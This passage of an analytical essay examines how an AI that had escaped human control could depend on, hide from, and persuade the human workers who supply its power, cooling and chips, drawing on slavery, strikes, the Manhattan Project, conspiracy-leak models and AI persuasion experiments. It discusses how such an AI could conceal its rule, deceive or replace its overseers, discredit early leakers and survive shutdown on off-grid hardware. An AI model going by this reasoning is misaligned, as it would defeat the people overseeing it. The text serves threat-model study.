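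The disadvantage is that a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. People plotting against Jamaica's planters had to reckon with many different masters, some more watchful than others. A single security flaw or misleading message could affect every copy of an AI on the same day. Such shared failures are part of why the AI populations in Lo and Zhao's model need people.

People who had the AI's file could also run a private copy and test how it responded to a strike or a false report, repeating the test thousands of times before trying the plan on the real one. Historical rebels could not test their plans on a copy of their master. An AI could protect itself by using several different models, but it would lose some of the similarity that makes copies good allies.

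### How soon a stoppage would hurt

A planter with a full storehouse could live for months if the field hands stopped work. But a stoppage at harvest could ruin his income for the year, because cut sugarcane spoils within a day or two unless it is milled. A data center has much smaller reserves. It needs constant electricity and almost constant cooling, and people work at every stage of supplying both.

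The table gives rough times for a typical site, assuming workers shut down a stage completely. If they only stayed home, automatic controls might keep many of these systems running for hours or days before something failed.

| Stage | Reserve | How soon running copies would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for power plants | Little at most gas plants, weeks of coal at coal plants, a year or more in a newly refueled reactor | Hours or days for gas, weeks for coal, a year or more for nuclear |
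| Power plants and grid | Batteries for minutes, then diesel generators for one to several days | Days, or minutes if the generators fail |
| Cooling | Spare pumps and chillers, but little stored cold | Minutes |
| Server repairs | Spare parts and idle machines | Gradually, over weeks or months |
| New chips | Chips already in use | Years |

A stoppage in fuel or power would harm everybody else more than a stoppage at any other stage. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds, and crews needed until the next morning to restore most of it. Grid workers who cut the power to stop an AI would also cut off homes, water pumps and, eventually, hospitals whose generators ran out of fuel. They might hesitate for that reason, and other people might turn against them. An AI that shared a grid with the public would be harder to cut off than one with its own power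 plant.

**Cooling** fails faster and affects fewer outsiders. In November 2025, a cooling failure at one data center near Chicago halted trading for about ten hours at CME, one of the world's largest futures markets. Many sites also depend on water for cooling, which takes millions of gallons a day according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). The power plants that supply data centers use far more water than the centers do. A data center technician can therefore shut down an AI in minutes, while a field hand could not incapacitate a planter even in a month.

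A halt to **repairs** would take effect more slowly, but the machines will always need them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Workers outside the data center can also be very hard to replace. According to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*, a full apprenticeship for electrical line workers takes four years, and getting a qualified crew on site takes six months in some regions.

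A stoppage in chip production would take longer to hurt an AI than a stoppage at any other stage. If every chip factory closed, the number of copies would soon stop growing, but the chips already installed would keep working for years.

Copying reduces the effect of these stoppages, because workers who shut down one data center stop only the copies running there. An AI could also keep a few chips running on solar panels and batteries, far from any grid. A strike might then leave it with hundreds of copies instead of millions. The AI would survive, but it might no longer be able to manage an economy or monitor the strikers.

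### Thousands of workers or tens of millions?

Workers' power also depends on how many of them an AI needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall before robots can do everything.

Cotra suggests that an AI population might eventually get by with about a thousand people doing unskilled work under an AI's instructions. Millions of robots would do most of the physical work, and people would do the rest, like the workers in highly automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Lee thinks such a society would need many more people, probably tens of millions, though he is unsure of the figure. The jobs he has in mind are scattered, so even if robots did 99 percent of each one, someone would have to be nearby for the remaining 1 percent. He adds that if an AI needed only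 a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and constantly repair them.

Lee and Cotra also differ on how easily an AI could learn what workers know. Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable. She also expects more capable systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

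Neither has a detailed count, and Cotra says she would like someone to make one. For scale, the US energy sector alone employed about 8.5 million people in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Most of their work serves customers other than data centers, but an AI would need more than its proportional share of these workers, because a power line needs much the same repair crew whether it supplies one data center or a whole city.

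Cotra and Lee may disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the AI is trying to do. Keeping existing chips running for a few years would take far fewer people than making new ones, which requires mines, chemical plants and the companies that supply them. Cotra has in mind an AI civilization "of reasonable size," while Lee is thinking about everything a modern economy produces.

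The number of workers an AI needs determines how many people it would have to control. Cotra says that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes important in takeover scenarios. An AI might find a few thousand volunteers among eight billion people and guard them in a handful of places. If it needed tens of millions, it would also have to keep farms, schools and hospitals working, and it could not put a guard beside every worker.

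The workers' skill matters as much as their number. An AI could easily replace a thousand people who carry boxes, but not a thousand engineers who were the only people who knew how to run a chip factory. Those engineers could also agree on a strike much more easily than ten million people could.

### What coal miners had that oil workers lacked

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped workers in industrial countries win the vote, shorter hours and welfare programs between the 1880s and the 1940s. Miners worked underground in small groups that supervisors rarely saw. Their coal then moved through a few railways and ports, so miners, railway workers and dockers could stop a country's energy supply by striking together.

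According to Mitchell, oil weakened coal workers. Producing the same amount of energy from oil took fewer workers, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines replaced many of the people who had loaded and hauled coal. If a strike closed one port, a tanker could sail to another. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged Europe's switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal miners.

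The history of mining gives reason to doubt that coal made workers powerful. Scottish law bound coal miners to their mines for life from 1606 until 1799. Alabama leased prisoners to coal companies until 1928, well into the period when Mitchell thinks coal gave miners power. These men also worked underground, but they could not leave, and the state punished them if they refused to work. Workers at a chokepoint gain little power from it if their masters can stop them from striking.

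Oil workers sometimes had power too. Strikes in Iran's oil industry in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. But when managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in December 2002, President Hugo Chávez stayed in power even though output collapsed. His government fired about 18,000 of them and restored much of the production within months. Oil's price and convenience also explain much of Europe's switch from coal more simply than a plan to defeat the miners does.

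Two British coal strikes show how much a strike's outcome depends on reserves. In 1972, miners kept fuel from reaching power stations, the government rationed electricity, and the miners won a large raise within seven weeks. When miners struck again in 1984, a different government had stockpiled coal at the power stations, and many Nottinghamshire miners kept working. The strike failed after a year. Between the two strikes, the miners' place in the supply chain had changed much less than the government's coal stocks and the miners' unity.

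For an AI, chip production is more like coal, because the workers are hard to bypass. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and its customers can't get most of them elsewhere. But a strike there would take years to hurt an AI, because the chips already in data centers would last that long, much as stockpiled coal kept British power stations running during the miners' strike that began in 1984. Computing is more like oil. Data center workers could stop an AI fastest, but they are also the easiest to bypass, because the AI can move its work to another data center almost as soon as a strike begins.

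Data center workers could keep the AI from moving its work elsewhere by stopping many sites at once. They would have a much better chance against an AI that controlled only a few data centers, or a single country whose neighbors refused to run copies of the AI.

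## Workers who do not know whom they serve

To stop an AI by shutting down many data centers at once, workers would first have to know that it existed. Enslaved people knew whom they served. A field hand in Jamaica, for example, knew who claimed to own him, who sold the sugar, and who would flog him if he stopped working. An AI could act through existing companies, managers and payment systems, so many of the people who kept it running might think they had ordinary jobs.

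### Four things a worker might not know

A worker can be unwitting in several ways, and each makes a different kind of resistance harder.

| What the worker does not know | What she might believe instead | What she is unlikely to do |
|---|---|---|
| That her employer is an AI | A human manager writes the messages | Object to working for an AI |
| What the work is for | The new cable will serve a hospital | Refuse to help with the real purpose |
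| That the AI answers to no human | The company's directors could switch it off | Notice that a takeover has happened |
| That others are in the same position | Nobody else has doubts | Expect anyone to join her |

A worker can have any of these gaps without the others. Many drivers and couriers already take instructions from software, but they assume that people run the company behind it. Most workers also know little about where their work ends up. A crew that repairs a power line does not know what the data center at the end of the line is computing, and an AI would not have to deceive the crew to keep them from finding out.

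An AI that had taken over would gain most from hiding that it answered to no human. A technician who knew that an AI set her schedule, but thought its owners could overrule it, would see nothing to revolt against. Even people who knew the truth might do nothing if each thought she was the only one who knew. To act together, they would need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the truth, knows that the others know it, and so on.

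### What enslaved people knew

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, the political scientist James C. Scott used "public transcript" for the way people speak and behave in front of those who dominate them, and "hidden transcript" for what they say among themselves. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), a blog post about the book, explains that Scott argued against the view that dominated people come to share their rulers' ideas. He thought observers believed this because they saw only the public performance. In their own quarters, enslaved people could "speak the words of anger" they had to swallow in front of their masters.

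The National Humanities Center's *Slaves’ Resistance on Southern Plantations* includes interviews from the 1930s in which former slaves described this double life to the Federal Writers' Project. William M. Adams, who had been a slave in Texas, remembered a white preacher who visited just before the Civil War. The preacher asked everyone who wanted to pray for a Southern victory to raise a hand. The slaves all raised their hands because they were afraid not to. That night they met in secret and agreed to pray for the North.

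Millie Williams recalled that when field workers saw a patroller ride by, one of them would start murmuring a warning phrase, and others took it up until the whole field was murmuring. This created common knowledge on a small scale, because each person heard the warning and could tell that the others had heard it too.

The interviews are limited as evidence because the speakers were old, most had been children under slavery, and many interviewers were white Southerners. But those conditions gave people more reason to soften their memories than to exaggerate their anger.

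Enslaved people's shared knowledge also cost their masters money. Scott, in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, lists the methods people use when open defiance is too dangerous, such as working slowly, stealing, pretending not to understand and running away. He argues that these acts look individual but rely on cooperation, because a person who steals from the master needs the others to keep quiet. In one family story from the interviews, a man killed seven hogs with a mallet before dawn. Everybody told the master the hogs had died of "malitis," and he let the slaves have the meat because he was afraid to eat it.

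Scott describes the same kind of cooperation on a national scale in Hungary, where peasants in the early 1950s hid land from a government that took much of their harvest. The peasants had no central plan, but "they knew they were not alone," and by 1954 an estimated 1.3 million acres had disappeared from the records.

People who knew who ruled them usually did not rebel. Scott attributes this to "tactical wisdom," since slave uprisings in the American South before the Civil War always ended in death. According to a reader's comment on *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, Timothy Mitchell gave more weight to resignation, arguing that peasants kept to small acts of resistance because they thought their exploitation was inevitable. Felix Haywood, who had been a slave in Texas, gave some support to Mitchell's view. He said that the Civil War would have been over at once if every Black man had picked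 up a gun and joined the Union side, but that he and the others could no more have shot their masters than flown.

Scott and Mitchell disagree about why people obeyed, but both describe people who knew whom they were obeying. An unwitting worker would have no hidden transcript about the AI. She might still complain about her manager and take long breaks, but she would not slow down to weaken a ruler she had never heard of, or protect a saboteur whose motives made no sense to her. An AI could therefore avoid some of the quiet resistance that masters faced every day.

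### How one person can stop a revolt

People who know they have a ruler and want to be rid of it still have to decide whether to act. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, assumed that each person's decision depends on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number who must join before she will, and it varies with what she could gain and lose. In a strike, for example, teachers who are easy to fire should have higher thresholds than teachers with tenure.

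Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. As Granovetter points out, a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

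The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are at or below *x*. If 60 percent have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will have joined by the next step. The process ends when nobody new joins in a step.

An AI would not have to fool everybody to prevent most of these riots, because unwitting workers would leave gaps like the one in the second crowd. Someone who does not know that there is anything to protest against will not join, whatever her threshold, so the riot stops when it reaches her. If each person in the first crowd has a one-in-ten chance of not knowing, the average number of rioters is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on, or about 9. If each has an even chance of not knowing, the average falls to 1.

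This example exaggerates the effect, because a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold is unusually fragile. In a real workforce, many people would have similar thresholds, so one person's absence would matter less. A strike also spreads information, because workers who saw their colleagues walk out would ask why, and some who had known nothing would then have a reason to join.

### When everyone finds out at once

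In the 1970s, many Iranians disliked the shah but did not know how many others felt the same way. Kuran (1989) reports in *Sparks and prairie fires* that a CIA study in September 1977 found the shah's position very secure. The shah left the country sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April.

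Kuran argues that people hide their discontent while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for supporting a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. Joining the opposition becomes more attractive as more people do it. By staying silent, people keep "even each other in the dark" about how weak the government is.

In one of Kuran's examples, everybody supports the government in public. If people expect less than 20 percent of the population to side with the opposition, any support the opposition gains soon disappears. If they expect more, the most discontented switch sides, others follow, and eventually everyone has switched. News that revealed how many people were secretly unhappy could therefore start a revolution without making anyone unhappier.

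Expectations could also have kept the riot from failing in Granovetter's second crowd. That crowd has one person with a threshold of 0, two with a threshold of 2, and one with each threshold from 3 to 99. If everyone expected just two others to act, the three people with the lowest thresholds would all start at once. The rest would follow one at a time until all 100 had joined.

Workers could learn in a single day who employed them and who was in control if a news report revealed that an AI had escaped human control and was employing millions of people. They would also know that their colleagues had seen the same report. Human masters rarely faced anything so sudden. Plots on plantations usually spread from person to person, which gave informers time to betray them, as happened in Jamaica in 1765. If an AI's whole workforce learned the truth on the same morning, the AI would have no small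 group of plotters to infiltrate.

The AI would also have trouble predicting how workers would react to learning that they served it, because they would not yet have formed an opinion about being ruled by it. They might seem content until they found out. A historical master could also misjudge his slaves' feelings about being ruled by him, but they already had those feelings.

But the news might change nothing. In another of Kuran's examples, no shift in expectations, however large, can start a revolution, because too few people want change badly enough to give up the benefits of loyalty. Workers who learned that they served an AI might still need their wages or fear losing electricity. The AI could also try to change their minds, which is a different task from keeping them ignorant.

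### The secret at Oak Ridge

On August 6, 1945, tens of thousands of workers in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned from the news about Hiroshima what they had been making. Oak Ridge was one of the main sites of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and roughly half a million over its lifetime, most of whom did not know its purpose.

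At one Oak Ridge plant, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. They were separating the uranium needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium, but their supervisors told them only how to respond to the needles. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know everything necessary for the job and nothing else.

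Many Manhattan Project workers were proud when they learned exactly what they had been making. Even before then, they had known that they worked for their own government in a war most of them supported. The project therefore shows that a huge workforce can serve a purpose it does not know, but not that it can be wrong about who is in charge.

The government could also protect the secret in ways that a hidden AI might not be able to. It fenced off whole towns, censored mail at Los Alamos, asked newspapers not to mention atomic research and could prosecute people who talked. An AI that had captured a government might use the same methods, but one hiding from the government would find them much harder to use.

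Secrecy also made some of the work worse. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians at Los Alamos, who did calculations for the bomb without knowing what the numbers meant, solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them the purpose, they found better methods and solved nine problems in three months. This is Feynman's own account, but the improvement is plausible because people who understand a calculation can look for better ways to do it. Turning knobs required no such understanding. An AI could more safely keep secrets from people whose work it could check with a dial than from engineers who had to use their judgment.

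The bomb designers at Los Alamos did have to know what they were building, and some of them told the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets. When President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. Truman had learned the details only that April, after he became president.

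So the secret stayed hidden from most Americans, but one of the governments most interested in it found out. A similar leak could be as dangerous to an AI in hiding as a front-page story, because a government that learned the truth could prepare to cut off the AI's data centers without telling any workers.

### Employers nobody has met

RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents could hire people, opened in February 2026. Users could post jobs on the site or directly from software. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them.

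Each listing had a label for the type of poster. The label was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers could not reliably tell whether they would be working for a person, an AI or some other automated system.

The researchers could not always tell whether a person or an AI had posted a job either, because a person can use software to post one and an AI can control a web browser and look like a person. Some listings contained hints. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, included the sentence "I need a body," and read as if an AI had written it, but it may still have been labeled as posted by a human.

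These workers may have known that an AI could be hiring them, since they had signed up for a site called RentAHuman. The company reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Many people may not mind taking a small job from an AI. If so, an AI would gain little by hiding what it was, though some have, including an AI shop manager that did not tell job applicants it was an AI. People might object much more if they learned that no human could overrule their employer, but the RentAHuman listings provide no evidence about that.

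The tasks were also small, such as a delivery in Barcelona at a set time, and the median payment was $25 per worker. An AI could combine many such errands into a larger project without explaining it to anyone, much as the managers at Oak Ridge divided up their work. But it could not run a chip factory this way, because the factory needs people who work together for years, know the machines and talk to one another at lunch.

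Hidden employers can also run whole offices. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign that, according to the news site The Record, operated a front research center in Latin America. The center's local staff apparently did not know who was behind it or what it was for.

Humans ran that center and used ChatGPT as a tool, so the case provides little evidence about whether an AI could organize such an office by itself. The staff could not have confessed to a plot they knew nothing about, but their ignorance did not fully protect the operators, because OpenAI could still identify them from their use of its software. Similarly, an AI's landlords, banks and electricity suppliers might notice something that its workers had missed.

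### How long could such a secret last?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long large conspiracies can stay hidden. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of revealing it each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance *L* that it has come out after *t* years is:

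*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks the secret in a given year. The rest of the formula adds up that risk over time.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as people who knew, and assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. This gave him a *p* of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people who know. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same *p*. A scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI gave a *p* sixty times higher.

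The table applies the formula to a small conspiracy of 1,000 people and to one of 400,000, roughly the number Grimes thought would have had to know if NASA had faked the moon landings.

| People who know | Chance of a leak per person per year | Time until a 5% chance of exposure | Time until a 50% chance | Time until a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.6 years | 170 years | 734 years |
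| 1,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 months | 3.2 years | 14 years |
| 400,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 days | 10 months | 3.7 years |
| 400,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 19 days | 8 months | 3 years |

For 1,000 people, the answer depends almost entirely on which scandal is used to estimate *p*. The secret has an even chance of lasting 170 years at the PRISM rate but only about three at the FBI rate. Grimes acknowledges that *p* probably varies widely between conspiracies. He also considers whether using only exposed secrets overstates the chance of a leak, since nobody can count the secrets still hidden. He thinks his generous assumptions about the number of people who knew more than make up for this.

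For 400,000 people, a sixtyfold increase in *p* barely changes the answer, which suggests a flaw in the formula. The part in square brackets is a probability, so it cannot be greater than 1, but the formula uses it as the expected number of leaks per year, which can be much greater than 1. Even if everybody on Earth knew a secret, the formula would give it a 37 percent chance of surviving for a year. If the number of leaks is calculated as *N* times *p* instead, a secret that 400,000 people know reaches a 50 percent chance of exposure in 5 months and a 95 percent chance in 22 months. For 1,000 people the correction makes almost no difference.

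Grimes himself corrected a different error in *Correction* (2016), which changed how the formula handles a group whose size varies over time. The original paper had suggested that the chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, but a secret that has come out cannot become hidden again. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

The assumption that a single leak is enough is also doubtful. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the bureau's forensic work, and they ignored him for years. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for decades. Somebody has to believe a leak and act on it, and an AI might be able to discredit the first few people who spoke up. However, Grimes also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would make secrets shorter-lived.

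The hardest part of applying the formula to an AI's workforce is deciding whom to count. Grimes says that only people who know enough about the deception belong in *N*. If *N* includes all 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, the formula gives a 71 percent chance of exposure within three years. But *Life* magazine guessed in 1945 that only a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. With *N* at 1,000, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

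Grimes did not apply this rule strictly when he estimated *p*. He counted the whole NSA, although far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 of them did, each was about a hundred times more likely to leak than his figure implies. Applying his lowest *p* to a small group of real insiders would therefore understate the chance of a leak. For an AI with 20 human accomplices, the FBI figure gives about a 2 percent chance of a leak in five years, compared with 0.04 percent for the PRISM figure.

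A human who wants help with a large deception has to tell other people, but an AI might need no human accomplices, because it could limit knowledge of its plans to its own copies. *N* would then be zero, and the formula would wrongly give no chance of exposure. People could still find the AI's messages, question its copies or notice where its money went. Copies might also leak the plans. The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but the copies' leaks would not be, because they share the same weaknesses.

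The people most likely to discover that an AI had taken control would be those who oversee it, such as engineers who monitor its behavior, executives who approve its plans and auditors who check its spending. The AI would have to deceive them, win them over or replace them. It could leave most miners, line workers and chip technicians alone, because their daily work would not show them whether executives still made the decisions. A slaveholder could not hide his rule from the people in his fields. While the secret lasted, an AI would be in a stronger position than any master, because the workers at its chokepoints would have no reason to use their power against it.

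But an AI could keep its control secret only by behaving like an employer that people controlled. It could fire workers, but it could not flog them or openly threaten their families, because workers would want to know who had ordered it. It would also have to serve human customers well enough to avoid suspicion. If a power company blacked out a city every evening to run one more data center, its line workers would ask who had made that decision.

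## Persuasion as a substitute for force

Once workers learned that an AI was in control, it would need another way to keep them working. Masters had this problem from the start, and many tried to convince the people they enslaved that obedience was right. An AI might be much better at this, and if it persuaded enough workers, it would need few guards.

### How slaveholders tried to win consent

In the 1830s Charles Colcock Jones, a Presbyterian minister and slaveholder in Georgia, published a catechism, a set of religious questions and answers, for enslaved people. Teachers read it aloud and pupils memorized it, because Southern states were making it illegal to teach slaves to read. In answer to one question, pupils learned to say that a slave should do his best to please his master even if the master was hard to please and punished him too much.

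Jones also wrote that half the congregation got up and left when he preached that a letter by the apostle Paul condemned running away. Afterwards some people told him that the Bible contained no such letter, and others told him that he preached to please the masters.

In 1807, missionaries in London tried to control what slaves in the West Indies read by printing them a Bible that left out most of Exodus, in which Moses leads an enslaved people to freedom. But Samuel Sharpe, the Baptist deacon who led Jamaica's Christmas rising of 1831, reportedly found support for it in the Gospels, where Jesus says that nobody can serve two masters. Sharpe also used church meetings to organize.

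Masters gave a few enslaved people lighter work, better food or authority over others. These privileges did not reliably make them loyal. Many organizers of the 1791 revolt in Saint-Domingue were drivers and coachmen, who could move around more freely than field hands. Nearly all enslaved people got holidays between Christmas and New Year's Day, and Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, thought these holidays were among the slaveholders' best protections against revolt.

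### Did enslaved people believe it?

American slaveholders liked to describe themselves as fathers caring for a family, "black and white." In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), the historian Eugene Genovese argued that this paternalism shaped both the slaveholders and the people they enslaved. History News Network's *Eugene D. Genovese, Historian of South, Dies at 82* summarizes his view that enslaved people compelled their owners to recognize their humanity, and kept their self-respect and hope of freedom while the owners kept their profits. Enslaved people came to treat a garden plot or a free Sunday as a right and objected when a master took it away. Genovese thought that by holding masters to their duties, they also partly accepted the masters' claim to rule.

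Scott, by contrast, thought that outward deference mostly hid dissent. *A nettlesome classic turns twenty five*, a Commonplace essay on Genovese's book, concludes that "the slaveholders were liars." It points out that paternalist language flourished between 1831 and 1861, as the interstate slave trade grew. Owners who talked about family were controlling enslaved people by threatening to sell their relatives.

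Both views predict deference on the plantation, so a better test is what enslaved people did when disobedience became safer. If paternalism had won their loyalty, many should have stayed with their owners by choice, but if they had been acting, their deference should have disappeared quickly.

The American Civil War came close to testing whether persuasion could keep enslaved people working without force. Hundreds of thousands fled to the Union army when it came near, and owners wrote in their diaries of their shock when trusted servants left. The owners seem to have believed in paternalism more than the people they enslaved did. Some people stayed, but they may have done so because of hunger, dangerous roads or small children rather than loyalty.

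The history of the churches is more favorable to Genovese. Before the Civil War, about 42,000 Black Methodists in South Carolina worshipped in churches with white members. By the 1870s only about 600 still did. Most of the others had kept the religion but left for churches of their own. Masters and missionaries had helped to change enslaved people's beliefs about God much more than their beliefs about masters.

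### What an AI could do that a preacher could not

A plantation preacher gave one sermon to hundreds of people, usually once a week. An AI could talk with every worker separately, at any hour, and remember that one technician had a sick mother and that another had complained about night shifts. Three sets of experiments give some idea of how persuasive such conversations might be.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Lin and colleagues used a similar scale to measure support for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. *AI out-persuades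 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the third set, which compared newer models with skilled human persuaders.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect right after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults | People who had no persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42 percent of the effect after a month, for one model |
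| US presidential election, 2024 | About 2,300 Americans | Their own earlier ratings, and people whose AI supported the other candidate | 2 to 3 points | About a third of the effect after a month |
| AI and human experts, 2026 | 4,055 people | People who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic | About 13 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

People may have moved less on Harris and Trump because they had firmer views about them than about most policies. According to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, even the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters was about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. Lin's team found larger shifts in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases.

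Information about the listener made AI models only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's explanation of her views, and sometimes her age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

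The amount of information mattered much more. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. An AI therefore seems to persuade more by giving people a lot of information quickly than by understanding each listener.

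Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

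In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought it had lied. An AI might not need to lie, since it could choose which true things to mention. Workers would be harder to fool about their own plant than about national politics, because a technician can check whether a new cooling pump works.

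All these figures measure stated opinions, mostly on subjects where changing one's mind had no personal consequences. Agreeing more with a housing policy is very different from working through a winter for a ruler one wants gone. The AI's effect in the 2026 experiments also shrank by 86 percent within months. A ruler could repeat the conversation every week, but none of these experiments tested whether repetition would prevent this.

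### From opinions to actions

An AI can persuade people to take small actions as well as to agree with it. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

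The arguments that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. If this also holds for larger acts, an AI would be better at recruiting sympathizers than at getting opponents to work for it. Recruiting sympathizers would be much more useful to an AI that needed thousands of workers than to one that needed tens of millions.

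AI persuasion has had mixed results when complying costs people money. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

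Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let about 2,000 readers choose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22 percent of readers who used an ordinary search page and 61 percent of those who used an AI told to promote those books. Fewer than one in four of the readers who chose a sponsored book with the AI noticed any bias. Afterward, the researchers offered each reader a dollar in place of the book. Most took it, and the AI's persuasion made no significant difference to how many did, so it changed which book people picked without measurably increasing what they would give up for it.

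A Google DeepMind team found a similar limit in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which compared people who talked to an AI with people who read one-sided information cards. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The AI changed beliefs about public policy, investments and health supplements, but it made people significantly more likely to commit money only in the investment task. Participants in that task hoped to get the money back with a profit, whereas those in the policy task would have been giving it away.

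In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the amounts they planned to give did not differ significantly. The average was £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice.

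That experiment is weak evidence that persuasion fails against self-interest, because nobody told the AI to persuade anyone. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37. It had adjusted to what people already wanted, which an AI trying to rule them might not do.

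Even £97 is far less than what a master took from a slave, or what an AI would take from people who obeyed it for years against their wishes. Churches, armies and revolutionary parties have persuaded people to give up that much, but they relied on friends, families and years of shared life as well as on argument. No experiment has shown that an AI could do the same by talking.

### A captive audience

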